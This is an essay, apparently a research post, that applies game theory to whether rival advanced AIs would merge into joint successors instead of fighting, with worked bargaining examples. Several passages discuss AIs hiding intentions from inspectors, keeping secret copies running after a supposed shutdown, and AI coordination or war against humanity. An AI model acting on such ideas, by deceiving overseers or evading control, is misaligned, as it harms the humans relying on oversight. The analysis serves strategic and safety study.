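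When members value money differently, such a contract can even help them. In Imai's example, player 1 values money in proportion to its amount, while players 2 and 3 value an amount x at √x, so extra money matters less and less to them. The Nash solution gives player 1 half of the prize and the others a quarter each. If players 2 and 3 send a single representative with the same preferences, they get only a third between them. If they instead keep bargaining individually and agree that player 3 will receive k × y² out of any joint earnings y, the square cancels player 3's square root. Player 3 then bargains as hard as player 1, and the pair gets two thirds. With k = 0.6, player 3 ends up with 0.27 and player 2 with 0.40.

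Allies can use this loophole, but AIs that have shut themselves down in favour of a successor cannot. Before shutting down, they could instead give the successor a goal that makes it bargain hard, but its rivals could do the same.

Because software can copy itself, outsiders also have a reason to reject any rule that gives each agent an equal share. If one of three agents split in two, it would hold two of four seats and raise its share from 1/3 to 1/2. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* treats such splitting as the counterpart of merging. AIs would probably base weights on something harder to multiply, such as computing power or military strength, and a merged agent keeps all the resources of the agents that formed it.

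### A rival that is growing stronger

Two agents can fail to agree even if nobody else is involved and neither has private information. Suppose that a prize yields 1 in each of two periods. If A and B fight in the first period, the winner takes the yield from both periods, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A's chance of winning is 0.8 in the first period but will be 0.2 in the second.

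War now is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to A and 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. To keep the peace, B can offer A at most the whole first-period yield of 1. In the second period, B could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting, so it will not let A have more than 0.3. Peace therefore gives A at most 1.3, which is less than 1.5, so A fights.

Both would prefer an agreement that gives A 1.6 over the two periods and B 0.4. To carry it out, B would have to hand A 0.6 in the second period, when it could fight and expect 0.7 for itself. A knows this in advance. If p_1 and p_2 are A's chances now and later, and c is each side's cost of war, then A attacks when

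p_1 − p_2 > (1 − p_1) + 2c

The left side is the fall in A's chances, here 0.6. The right side, here 0.4, is the most that B can add to A's first-period share beyond A's present strength (0.2) plus the two costs of war (0.2 together). If A's later chance were 0.5, the fall would be only 0.3 and a peaceful bargain would be possible.

Fearon identified this commitment problem in 1995. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) makes it more central, arguing that private information explains long wars poorly and that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems too. In Powell's account, the two sides are dividing a flow of benefits, and to buy off a temporarily stronger opponent, the weaker side must promise at least as much as that opponent could win by force. If power then shifts far and fast enough toward the weaker side, it will want to break the promise, so the stronger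 side acts while it can. Powell finds the same mechanism in preventive wars, in attacks made to gain the advantage of striking first, and in disputes over territory that would make its holder stronger.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that AI makes such shifts likely because capabilities tend to rise predictably with more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly as models grow, and AI systems may increasingly improve AI systems, making progress self-reinforcing. The sudden jumps concern him most, because Fearon argued in 1996 that rational rivals may be able to bargain their way through a continuous shift. In the example above, a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 spread over many periods would give B time to make many smaller concessions.

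Goldstein writes about a conflict between AIs and humanity, in which he expects one side to improve much faster than the other. Two AIs might improve at the same pace, which would leave the odds between them unchanged. His argument would still apply to them if one had a better method of self-improvement or access to more hardware. His evidence for sudden jumps comes mainly from test scores, and he says there is no obvious way to convert a test score into a chance of victory. So the evidence for rapid change is stronger than the evidence for a shift in the balance of power as large as the model requires.

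The rivals might bargain over the growth itself. If B accepted a limit that kept A's later chance at 0.4 or higher, A could get at least 1.5 from peace and would have no reason to attack. But B would have to give up some of its future strength, and A would need to be able to check that B was keeping to the limit. Goldstein doubts that such disputes allow an easy compromise, because even a limited right to self-improvement shifts power to a limited extent.

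### Merging before the shift

A merger would remove the difficulty if A and B could complete it in the first period. They build a successor that directs, say, 80 per cent of the value of both periods to A's goals and 20 per cent to B's, which gives them 1.6 and 0.4, then hand over everything and shut down. In the second period, there is no separate B to demand better terms. The successor inherits B's capacity for growth and uses it for both parents' goals. Any division that gives A between 1.5 and 1.7 would be at least as good for both as war, and none requires a party to give up value later, after it has become stronger.

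When power is shifting, treaties fail because they leave later decisions to an agent with a motive to break them. Shifting power is therefore as much a reason to merge quickly as an obstacle to merging. An objection to merging based on shifting power has to be that the parties cannot complete the handover safely or in time.

If A moves its assets first, it weakens itself before B has given up anything. Under the 80–20 deal, B gets 0.4 in total, so it would rather fight once its chance of winning rises above 0.25, since 0.25 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.4. That chance started at 0.2, so A's first step can shift the odds by at most five percentage points before B makes a matching transfer. Smaller steps are safer but take longer. If the process runs into the second period, B can expect 0.7 from fighting for that period's yield but only 0.2 from an evenly spread deal, so it will pull out, and it has a reason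 to stall until then.

### Expropriation after the deal

In the discussion of Dai's essay on easy coordination between AIs, another participant proposed that war happens only if the two sides do not both know who would win. Dai replied that this assumes they can enforce agreements. Suppose both know that country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9 and that the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die that gives A a 0.9 chance of winning. But if A lost the roll, nothing would stop it from invading anyway, with the same chance of success. B's chance of losing everything would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B should refuse the lottery.

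B might instead surrender in return for compensation that it values as much as its one-in-ten chance of surviving. But after the takeover A could seize all of B's property, including the compensation.

A merger could avoid both outcomes. In Dai's example, the winner is still the original A, with its original goals. In a merger, A disappears too, and B is protected because the successor wants to serve B's goals as well as A's. In the version where the weights are drawn by lot, both sides hand over their assets before they learn the result. But if the successor secretly serves only A, B is in the position of the country that surrendered, so B's protection depends on whether it can find this out before it hands over its assets.

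### Whether AIs can check a joint successor

The AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned the suggestion in Dai's essay that AIs could combine their utility functions. An advanced AI might act as if it were maximising something, he wrote, while its utility function lay somewhere inside a neural network in a form that is hard to write down. He also thought that coordination might be harder for AIs than for humans. People have bodies, which makes it difficult for them to hide from a government and easier to punish those who cheat. A program that can copy itself anywhere in the world may be able to break an agreement relatively easily. AIs may also differ from each other more than people do in their goals and ways of thinking, which would make it harder for them to predict one another.

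Dai answered that the AIs would not need to write down their utility functions. They could isolate the parts of their networks that encode these functions and train a new system on a weighted average of the outputs, though they would probably still have to look inside the networks to settle the weights. He expected any AIs that could not separate out their goals in this way to lose to those that could, because the latter would be able to merge. This assumes that AIs with separable goals can be nearly as capable as the rest, which nobody has shown.

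In 2023 another participant repeated the objection, saying that the claim now seemed little better than proposing that humans merge their utility functions. Dai replied that he still thought self-improving AIs would probably end up with utility functions or some other stable, explicit record of their values, since this protects them against manipulation and unintended change. But he said they could merge without one, by negotiating and jointly building a successor whose values are a compromise. He compared this to people having and raising children together, and expected AIs to do it much more easily and effectively, and with far fewer resources. He added that AIs with simple values, such as wanting paperclips, would have an advantage, which he considered bad news for humans.

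The reply relies on his 2008 point that two parents can check a successor as they build it, which is easier than inspecting an AI that already exists. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes a similar case, in which an agent appoints a delegate for a single negotiation and trains it in full view of the other side. According to the essay, this is unlikely to be enough, because someone still has to enforce the result, and that probably takes a more generally capable agent. A successor that inherits everything would have to be at least that capable, which would make it harder to inspect.

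The essay gives other reasons for caution. If advanced AIs resemble today's large neural networks, they may be as opaque to each other as human brains are, or more so, since humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them for cooperation. An AI could redesign itself to be easy to read, but a rival could not readily rule out that it had first changed something in its surroundings. If one side is more skilled than the other, even in a narrow area, it might hide its intentions where the other does not know to look. The gap in skill would also matter while two AIs were building a successor together.

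The essay illustrates how hard it can be to read a mind with a nematode worm that researchers still cannot fully explain, though it has only 302 neurons. A reader objected that researchers could not simulate the worm because they had its wiring diagram but not the strengths of the connections. An AI that receives a complete copy of another network has both. Another reader suggested that AIs at roughly human level could use such a copy without understanding it, by placing it in invented situations where it could betray its partner and watching what it did. This would work only if the copy could not tell an invented situation from a real one. The first reader thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AIs would find it easier to examine a network than to hide intentions in it. Neither side has tested these judgements, which concern systems that do not exist yet.

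A trusted inspector would help if the parties could find one, but Dai worried in 2008 that none would be left once only two blocs remained. The essay's remedy is for several AIs to build an arbitrator together. It would have far more computing power than any of them and no goals of its own, and it would judge whether each AI meant what it promised. With several builders of similar ability, each could be fairly confident that nobody had secretly biased the result. Two blocs would have only each other to watch, but if they could still build a neutral arbitrator, they could presumably build a joint successor the same way and would not need the arbitrator. The worry about the missing third party is therefore strongest for AIs that want to alter their own goals and remain separate, which was the case Dai had in mind.

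An arbitrator would also use resources. In the two-period example, war would destroy 0.2 of a total of 2, so the parties would give up at most a tenth of everything they own to avoid it. The essay notes that the arbitrator would have to grow along with the AIs it judges, and that the gains from cooperation might not cover the resources it uses.

Intermediaries are an easier option. If A cannot read C, but both can trust B because B resembles one of them and has a long history with the other, B can vouch for each to the other. This gives B bargaining power of its own. Suppose that any two of the three, or all three together, could earn a total of 1 by cooperating, but that A and C can cooperate only through B. The Myerson value, a standard method of dividing the gains, gives B 2/3 and the others 1/6 each, compared with 1/3 each if all three could deal directly. B would give up this position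 by merging with either A or C, and the merger would also remove the intermediary that other AIs had used to check on each other.

Dai's reply concerns only the successor that the parents build, so even a perfect inspection of that successor would leave Ngo's point about copies unanswered. A could help build an honest successor, transfer its known assets and publicly shut down while a hidden copy of A kept running elsewhere with some resources. The importance of this problem depends on what a small hidden agent could do against a successor that holds nearly everything. If attack is much easier than defence, even a small reserve could be enough for the copy to renegotiate the bargain.

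## Staying outside while others merge

If two AIs negotiate a merger and one refuses, there is no merger. With three or more, the others can merge without the one that refused, and this may leave it better or worse off. Economists call this effect on outsiders an externality. An agent that refuses or delays in order to benefit from the others' agreement, or to get better terms, is holding out.

Suppose that three equally strong AIs, A, B and C, each get 6 units of value a year while they guard against one another. If all three merged, they would get 24 in total, or 8 each if the successor served their goals equally. If only A and B merge, C could gain or lose. A helpful pair stops fighting over resources that all three use, so C can spend less on defence, and the pair gets 13 while C gets 9. A hostile pair uses its combined strength to take resources from C, which gives the pair 17 and leaves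 C with 3.

| Arrangement | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody merges | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| A and B merge into a helpful pair | 6.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 22 |
| A and B merge into a hostile pair | 8.5 | 8.5 | 3 | 20 |
| All three merge | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

Whichever kind of pair A and B would make, the total is highest when all three merge.

### Waiting for a helpful pair

C gets 8 from a full merger and 9 from staying out while A and B form a helpful pair, so it stays out. A and B can reason the same way, so each of the three could demand 9 to join. Those demands would total 27, but the merger yields only 24.

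A and B might announce that either all three merge or nobody does. If C believed them, it would join, because it would get 8 from the merger and 6 if nobody merged. But once C has refused, A and B get a total of 13 if they merge and 12 if they don't, so they will merge anyway. C can work this out in advance and ignore the announcement. To make the threat effective, A and B would have to bind themselves beforehand never to merge without C. Designing a successor that needs the assets of all three would not be enough, because A and B could later design another that needs only two.

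The stability of a full merger therefore depends on what an agent expects the others to do if it leaves. The core is the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on by leaving. If C expects A and B to separate after it leaves, it can expect only 6, and the equal division is in the core. If C expects them to stay together, the core is empty. *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (Ray and Vohra, 2001) describes earlier studies of pollution control that simply assumed a response. One assumed that the remaining coalitions would stay as they were, and another that they would break up into single agents. An older definition of the core lets a departing group assume that everyone else will stop contributing. Ray and Vohra consider this an unreasonable forecast and ask what the others would do in their own interest.

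C can still join later. After A and B have merged, admitting C would raise the total from 22 to 24. If the pair and C split this gain equally, the pair gets 14 and C gets 10. A and B then have 7 each, so C does best by joining last. The equal split treats the pair as one bargainer, as in the joint-bargaining paradox. If the pair counts as two, C still gets about 9.7.

Each AI then has a reason to try to join last. Suppose the payoffs recur every year and each AI values a unit next year at 95 per cent of a unit now. Joining at once gives an AI 7 units a year. If it waits a year, it loses 1 unit, because it gets 6 in the meantime, but being the last to join brings 3 more units in every later year. Those extra units have a discounted value of 57, so waiting is worthwhile if it raises the AI's chance of being last by even 2 percentage points. Patient agents gain the most from merging because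 they can set a one-off loss against centuries of benefits, but the same patience gives them the most to gain from waiting. While all three wait, they lose a total of 6 units a year.

### Rushing into a hostile pair

C would get 3 if it stayed out next to a hostile pair, so it is eager to join. The full merger is unstable because any two agents would get 17 as a pair, but 16 between them from an equal three-way division.

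Unequal divisions do not help. Suppose A and B get 8.5 each and C gets 7. C can propose a pair to A, offering A 9 of the pair's 17 and keeping 8, and both gain. To rule out every such proposal, each pair of agents would need to get at least 17 together. The three pairs' totals would then add up to at least 51 and count each agent twice, so the merger would have to yield at least 25.5. It yields 24, so the core is empty.

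If A and B merge and later admit C, the total rises from 20 to 24. An equal split of the gain gives the pair 19 and C 5. Each member of the pair ends up with 9.5, almost twice as much as C, so every agent wants to be in the first pair. This could make them careless about checking their successor, since an AI that takes longer may find that the other two have merged without it. Dai's case for merging depends on the parents doing this check before they hand over their assets.

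Whether a merger helps or hurts outsiders therefore largely decides whether agents wait or rush to merge. The outsider's income rises from 6 to 9 if the other two form a helpful pair and falls to 3 if they form a hostile one. When the effect on the outsider is small, the way the parties bargain also matters. If C's income stayed at 6 while the pair got 13, C could join later and receive 8.5 if the pair counted as one bargainer, or about 7.7 if it counted as two. C would wait if it expected the pair to count as one and join at once if it expected the pair to count as two.

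A merger of AIs could help outsiders by ending a rivalry that wasted resources, and harm them by creating a stronger opponent. Where attack is easy, the harm probably dominates, and AIs would hurry to merge, but where defence is easy, outsiders can safely benefit from the others' peace, so holding out is more attractive.

The economist Eric Maskin, in *How Can Cooperative Game Theory Be Made More Relevant to Economics*, points out that the standard theory of coalitions assumes there are no externalities. The theory gives each coalition a single value that does not depend on what other coalitions do. C would therefore have only one value alone, but in the example that value can be 3, 6 or 9. Maskin considers externalities central to economics, as in competition between companies or trade between nations.

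*Equilibrium Coalition Structures in Three-Player Symmetric Games* (2025) analyzes how three identical agents form coalitions when there are externalities. In one of its methods, an agent considers each coalition size, predicts how the remaining agents would then group themselves, and chooses the size with the highest value per member. With a helpful pair, an agent that stays alone expects the other two to merge, because they get 6.5 each by merging and 6 each by staying separate. Staying alone therefore gives it 9, compared with 6.5 in a pair and 8 in a full merger, so it does not merge. With a hostile pair, staying alone gives 3, joining a pair gives 8.5 and the full merger gives 8, so two agents merge and leave out the third. In both cases, the agents' total is less than the 24 they would get from a full merger.

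The paper's other method, from Ray and Vohra (1997), starts from the full merger and lets agents break away if they would gain after all further departures. It predicts the same outcomes for both examples, though only narrowly in the hostile case. If the hostile pair got 16.5 rather than 17, a very unequal full merger would be stable, with 3 for one agent and 10.5 for each of the others. Neither agent receiving 10.5 could gain by leaving, because a partner would need at least the 6 it could get alone, which leaves at most 10.5 of the pair's 16.5.

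Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra have also extended Nash's bargaining formula to groups in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Ray 2025). Their formula subtracts an individual's outside option from its payoff, but treats what a subgroup could get by itself as a limit on acceptable deals. A helpful pair could get 13 by itself, which sets no effective limit because equal shares already give any two agents 16. A hostile pair could get 17, and no division gives all three pairs that much.

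### Takeovers

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart described the best-known case of this kind of waiting in a 1980 paper on company takeovers. Suppose a company's shares are worth 10 each and would be worth 15 if a more capable buyer took control. The buyer offers 13, on condition that enough shareholders accept. A small shareholder knows its decision will hardly affect the outcome, and that a share it keeps will be worth 15 if the bid succeeds, so it refuses 13. Everyone reasons this way and the bid fails, although it would have benefited all of them. The buyer would have to offer 15, which leaves no profit to cover the cost of making the bid.

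Grossman and Hart's remedy was to let a successful buyer reduce the value of the shares it did not acquire. If the buyer could push an unsold share down to 12, shareholders would accept 13. The takeover would then harm those who stayed out instead of helping them. A merged pair of AIs could end a holdout in the same way, by making C worse off outside the merger. If C's income fell from 9 to 5, it would have done better to accept 8 at the start. The threat works best if C hears about it before deciding, and the pair must be able to carry it out without losing much.

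### Deciding whether to take part

The Coase theorem holds that voluntary agreements lead to efficient outcomes if enforcing them costs nothing. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argued that economists had overlooked part of what "voluntary" means. Each agent first decides for itself whether to join the talks, and only those that join then bargain.

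With a helpful pair, suppose that each AI decides whether to attend without knowing what the others will do, that those who attend merge, and that nobody can join later. If both of the others attend, an AI gets 9 by staying away and 8 by attending. If only one of the others attends, it gets 6 by staying away and 6.5 by attending. If neither attends, its choice makes no difference. Three identical AIs with no way to agree on who stays away might each attend with probability one half, in which case attending and staying away both give 6.75 on average.

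| Number who attend | Chance | Result | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | All three merge | 24 |
| 2 | 3/8 | Two merge and one stays out | 22 |
| 0 or 1 | 1/2 | Nobody merges | 18 |

They could also settle into a pattern in which two AIs always attend and the third never does. None would then want to change its choice, but each would prefer to be the one that stays away.

Dixit and Olson found outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient in a simple model of a public good, a benefit that nobody can be excluded from. Even very small transaction costs eliminated the efficient outcome. In the example above, if attending cost just over 0.125, about 2 per cent of what each AI gets alone, each AI would do better to stay away, whatever probability of attending they all chose. Identical AIs with no way of coordinating would then all stay away.

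In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, Tore Ellingsen and Elena Paltseva (2011) studied the same idea for club goods, from which the providers can exclude others. Outsiders then get nothing for free, but some agents can still profit by staying away while the others provide the good and negotiating access afterwards, as C does when it joins the pair for 10. The paper gives examples in which the only equilibrium is inefficient under a variety of bargaining procedures.

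In a later article, *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen found that all the equilibria they consider are efficient when there are two parties, whether participation is compulsory or voluntary. With more than two parties and voluntary participation, in some situations none of them is efficient. So this obstacle disappears if only two AIs are left.

### How many blocs form

Holding out is profitable only if the others still merge. In a large group, one holdout may encourage others, and the prospect of further departures can deter the first. Ray and Vohra show this with an example in which regions pay to reduce pollution. A region's effort z benefits every region by z and costs that region z²/2. A region on its own chooses an effort of 1. In a bloc of s regions, each takes into account the benefit to all s members and chooses an effort of s, so the bloc's total effort is s².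 Each member gets the total effort of all regions minus s²/2.

With four regions, a region that stays alone expects the other three to form a bloc. Total effort is then 1 + 9 = 10, and the lone region gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, where 0.5 is the cost of its own effort. If all four cooperated, each would get 16 − 8 = 8. So one region stays alone, and the three in the bloc get 5.5 each.

With five regions, if one left the bloc, a second would leave too. The first to leave would then face a bloc of three and another lone region, and would get 10.5 from a total effort of 11. Full cooperation gives each region 25 − 12.5 = 12.5, so nobody leaves.

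| Regions | Payoff from staying alone | Payoff from full cooperation | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | All cooperate |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | All cooperate, if regions choose the larger bloc when indifferent |
| 4 | 9.5 | 8 | One alone and a bloc of three |
| 5 | 10.5 | 12.5 | All cooperate |

Full cooperation fails with six or seven regions, occurs with eight, and then does not occur again until there are 13. The exact numbers depend on the cost formula, but Ray and Vohra also prove more generally that some cooperation always takes place among identical agents, and that if n of them form k blocs, 2^(k−1) is less than n. A thousand agents would therefore form at most ten blocs.

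They also guarantee that the total surplus exceeds the most that half as many agents could achieve. In the pollution example, the maximum surplus grows with the cube of the number of regions, so this guarantees only an eighth of what full cooperation would yield. The actual surplus can be much higher. The four regions get 26 in total, out of a possible 32.

Ray and Vohra assume that agents have complete information and can make binding agreements, so neither secrets nor broken promises cause the inefficiency. They also assume that a bloc's membership is fixed once it forms and that a region which chooses to stay alone remains alone. They acknowledge that this assumption matters and say it is unclear how to drop it. AIs could presumably reopen talks, and an outsider could ask to join a merged pair years later.

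### When renegotiation leads to a full merger

Gomes and Jehiel (2004), in *Dynamic Processes of Social and Economic Interactions*, model agents who can repeatedly rearrange their coalitions. In each period, an agent drawn at random may propose a change and offer payments to those involved. In the paper's application to coalitions, the change happens only if everyone whose coalition would change agrees. With three agents, two can therefore merge without the third's consent, but a merger of all three can break up only if all three agree.

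They find that if merging everyone is the efficient arrangement, sufficiently patient agents reach it after a finite number of periods, with or without externalities and wherever they start. The important condition is that there is an efficient arrangement no group can leave in a way that harms an agent whose consent it doesn't need. Once all three AIs have merged, any departure needs the consent of all three, so the full merger meets this condition whether pairs are helpful or hostile. Both examples therefore end with everyone merged, though perhaps after some years at 18, 20 or 22 rather than 24.

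Hyndman and Ray (2007), in *Coalition Formation with Binding Agreements*, also let agents renegotiate, but only with the full consent of those who signed the existing agreement. The results depend on externalities and on the number of agents:

- Without externalities, the agents always end up with an efficient arrangement, whatever their number.
- With externalities and three agents, each has enough veto power for a general result. If they are patient enough, there is at least one starting point from which an equilibrium leads to an efficient arrangement.
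- With externalities and four agents, there are cases in which no equilibrium is efficient, even in the long run and from any starting point, if strategies depend only on the current situation.
- With any number of agents, if a full merger can always match what separate blocs would achieve, giving every agent at least as much, then the agents eventually reach an efficient arrangement under the same restriction on strategies.

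The condition in the last result is plausible for AIs in principle, because a merged agent could run two separate divisions if that worked better than one. But it would fail if merging itself used up resources or were dangerous, for example because nobody would be left outside to notice a flaw in the successor. *Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities* (de Clippel and Serrano, 2008) also shows that two of Maskin's three-agent results do not extend to four agents, and gives a four-agent example in which no coalition benefits outsiders and the only solution is inefficient.

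Gomes and Jehiel give an example in which a full merger is ruinous. Three agents get 1 each if they stay apart. Any two can form a pair and get 2 each, which leaves the third with −2. Staying apart is efficient, with a total of 3, but the agents cannot settle there. A and B gain by forming a pair, and C would then pay to undo it or to change places with one of them. The agents keep moving between arrangements forever. Gomes and Jehiel conclude that a group will sometimes move to an inefficient state to improve its bargaining position at somebody else's expense.

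Patience makes this worse. In another of their examples, three legislators choose among four policies by majority vote. One policy gives each of them 1.6 per period. Each of the others gives the three legislators 1.5, 1 and 0 in some order, so all three prefer the first policy. When the legislators discount the future heavily, they adopt the first policy and keep it. When a payoff next period is worth 90 per cent of the same payoff now, they cycle among the three worse policies, because any two can gain by moving to a policy that hurts the third and then bargaining for concessions. If agents could sign long-term contracts that bound all their future moves, they would go straight to the efficient state and stay there.

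Agents can also be stuck in an arrangement that all of them dislike. Suppose that A and B are in a partnership that gives them 5 each and leaves C with nothing. If they dissolved it, all three would get 6. But B and C could then form a partnership that gives them 10 each and leaves A with nothing. A foresees this and refuses to release B, so the partnership continues. To get A's consent, B and C could pay A or promise never to join forces. A merged AI whose parents have shut down would face a similar obstacle if its parents' goals were better served apart, because splitting up would expose the weaker side to a merger between the other side and a third agent.

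The consent rule also matters for the helpful pair. Suppose instead that an agent can leave a merger whenever it likes and that each arrangement lasts at least a year. If C leaves the full merger, it gets 9 in the first year. But A and B can then separate, accepting 6 each for a year so that all three can negotiate a new full merger. C also gets 6 that year, for a total of 15 over the two years, less than the 16 it would have had by staying. A and B's threat to separate, which was not credible when they had only one choice to make, can therefore deter C when they can merge again later. If outsiders got 11, C would have 17 over the two years and would leave, and the three could keep merging and separating indefinitely.

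If A and B merged irreversibly, they would lose this threat, because they could no longer separate to put pressure on C. Permanence protects A and B from each other, as it did when power was shifting, but it can also strengthen the position of an agent that joins late. A and B could try to keep the threat by agreeing before they merge on conditions under which their successor would split its assets between two new agents, one with A's original goals and one with B's. This would work only if C believed that the successor would split.

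Blocs may be able to cooperate without merging any further. Heitzig (2011) studied hierarchical agreements, in which existing coalitions sign agreements with each other, and found that these can lead to efficient outcomes in a standard model of competing firms and in a public-goods example relevant to climate treaties. In the AI case, the merged pair would remain one agent and sign a treaty with C. That would recover the gain from cooperation, but C would stay separate and the AIs would again have to spend resources enforcing a treaty.

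### Experiments with people and language models

Laboratory experiments show that people will leave others out even when including everyone would yield more. In Okada and Riedl's *Inefficiency and Social Exclusion in a Coalition Formation Game* (1999), one person in each group of three chose a coalition of either all three or two, and proposed how to divide its payoff. Responders could punish an unfair offer by rejecting it. A pair was worth 6.7 to 30 per cent less than the full group, and anyone left out got nothing.

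A large majority of proposers chose the pair. Their choices wasted between 5 and 20 per cent of the possible total and excluded between a sixth and almost a third of the participants. Okada and Riedl attribute this to the proposers' self-interest combined with their fear of rejection. If the full group of three is worth 100, an equal split gives each person 33, but a pair worth only 70 can give each member 35. So a proposer who expects to have to share fairly does better with one partner than with two. In the 2005 journal version, Riedl and Okada report that participants usually chose the inefficient coalition when its value was relatively high.

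The experiment resembles the hostile pair, because the outsider did badly and its best hope was to be included. It offers little evidence about waiting, since nobody could profit by staying out. The exclusion depended partly on human reactions to unfairness, which AIs may lack. An AI that accepted any offer better than nothing would settle for a smaller share, so a proposer would have less reason to leave it out.

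People's choice of partners can also depend on minor similarities. Tremewan (2010, *Group Identity and Coalition Formation*) sorted participants into groups by their taste in paintings, then had three people at a time divide a sum of money by majority vote. When two came from one group and the third from the other, the third earned significantly less, largely because the other two more often split the money between themselves. Where any two of three AIs could form the first pair, an equally trivial similarity might help two of them pair up. Similarity could matter more among AIs than among people, because AIs with similar designs might also find it easier to check each other's intentions.

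Few experiments have had language models form coalitions. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) quotes earlier work that calls cooperative game theory with language models "underexplored" and notes that groups of two or three agents are too small to study how coalitions form. It proposes a formal model of language-model agents and a five-step procedure that guides them in comparing possible coalitions.

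*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents. Each agent compares possible coalitions by looking a limited number of steps ahead, and a mechanism checks its moves. The paper gives a lower limit of 1 − nε − η for the probability that the result is stable, meaning that no agent wants to switch coalitions. In this formula, n is the number of agents, ε is the highest probability that any one agent misreports its preferences, and η is the probability that the agents do not look far enough ahead. If ε were 2 per cent and η were 5 per cent, the lower limit would be 87 per cent for four agents and 63 per cent for 16.

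Both papers use hedonic games, in which an agent cares only about who is in its own coalition. An agent that stays alone does equally well whether or not the others merge, so these games leave out the externalities that make an agent wait or rush. Even perfectly stable results would therefore not show how language models behave when they could benefit from other agents' mergers.

If many agents from one developer acted together, that would be weak evidence that rival AIs would merge. These agents probably share much of their training and many of their aims, so they would not have to give up goals that the others opposed, and they would have little independent bargaining position to lose. Rival AIs with different goals would face both losses, and they would also have to decide whether to trust a partner whose design they did not know.

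## Hidden strength and the risk of a rejected offer

The calculations about holding out assumed that every AI knew what the others could get without a deal. An AI that does not know its rival's strength has to guess what the rival will accept. If it guesses too low, the rival refuses, and a merger that would have suited both fails. Fearon gave this as one of his two main explanations for war, and it can happen even when both sides reason well.

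### One offer to a rival of unknown strength

A and B again dispute a prize worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. B is either weak, with a 0.4 chance of winning the war, or strong, with a 0.8 chance. Economists call these B's types. B knows its own type, but A does not. A makes a single offer, and if B rejects it, they fight.

Weak B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 from war, so it accepts any share of at least 0.3. Strong B expects 0.7, so it needs at least that much. A therefore has only two offers worth considering, 0.3 and 0.7. An offer in between would give weak B more without winning over strong B, and an offer below 0.3 would lead to war with both types. If A offers 0.7, both types accept and A keeps 0.3. If A offers 0.3, weak B accepts and A keeps 0.7, but strong B fights and A expects 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

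Compared with the safe offer, the low offer gains A 0.4 if B is weak and loses it 0.2 if B is strong. If A thinks B is strong with probability q, the low offer is better when

0.4 × (1 − q) > 0.2 × q

which is true whenever q is below 2/3.

| Chance that B is strong | A expects from offering 0.3 | A expects from offering 0.7 | A's choice | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 25% |
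| 50% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 60% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0% |

If B is equally likely to be weak or strong, A makes the low offer and war follows half the time. Each war wastes 0.2. The low offer is still A's best choice given what it knows, because offering 0.7 would give too much away if B were weak.

More generally, suppose the two types' minimum shares differ by D and war would cost the two sides S in total. A makes the low offer when q is below D / (D + S). At even odds, A takes the risk only if D is larger than S, so it needs to know B's strength only to within about the combined cost of war. If B's chance of winning were either 0.55 or 0.65, A would make the safe offer and there would be no war. If instead war cost each side only 0.01, A would make the low offer unless it was at least 95 per cent sure that B was strong.

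The example above adapts an argument by Fearon. In his formal model, B's cost of fighting is unknown to A, instead of its strength, and that cost can take any value. Suppose that A and B are evenly matched, that war costs A 0.1, and that B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4. A does best to demand 0.65 of the prize. B prefers war to the remaining 0.35 whenever its cost is below 0.15, so war follows 37.5 per cent of the time. The risk disappears only if A's cost is at least 0.4, the highest B's cost could be.

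### Why B cannot simply tell A

If B announced its type before A made an offer, A would learn nothing from the announcement. Suppose A offered 0.7 to a B that claimed to be strong and 0.3 to a B that admitted to being weak. Weak B would gain 0.4 by claiming to be strong, so both types would make the same claim, and at even odds A would still offer 0.3. Fearon proved for his own model that, as long as A does not choose its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war does not change.

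He illustrates the problem with the July 1914 crisis. The Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had reason to say this whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

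A state can make an announcement more believable by backing it with a burdensome action, such as building weapons, mobilising troops, signing an alliance or stationing soldiers abroad. Fearon points out that such a signal is informative only if a weaker or less determined state might not want to send it. The actions that best meet this condition create a real danger of war, so signalling does not remove that risk and can even increase it.

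In the example with two types, costly signals fail for another reason. Strong B expects 0.7 from war and would get 0.7 from A if A recognised its strength, so it would give up nothing to be recognised, while weak B would give up as much as 0.4 to pass as strong.

### Proof and silence

B might be able to prove its strength, so that A need not take its word. Sanford Grossman, who had studied takeovers with Hart, analysed a seller in this position in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). In his example, a shopper sees a closed box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say as little as it likes, but it cannot lie. If the seller says there are at least six apples, the shopper concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the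 seller says nothing, the shopper concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number. Economists call this unravelling and also credit it to Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, published the same year.

The same reasoning can apply to strength. Suppose B's chance of winning is 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, each equally likely, and A and B split the gain from avoiding war equally. Because war would do equal damage to both sides, B's share then equals A's estimate of B's chance of winning.

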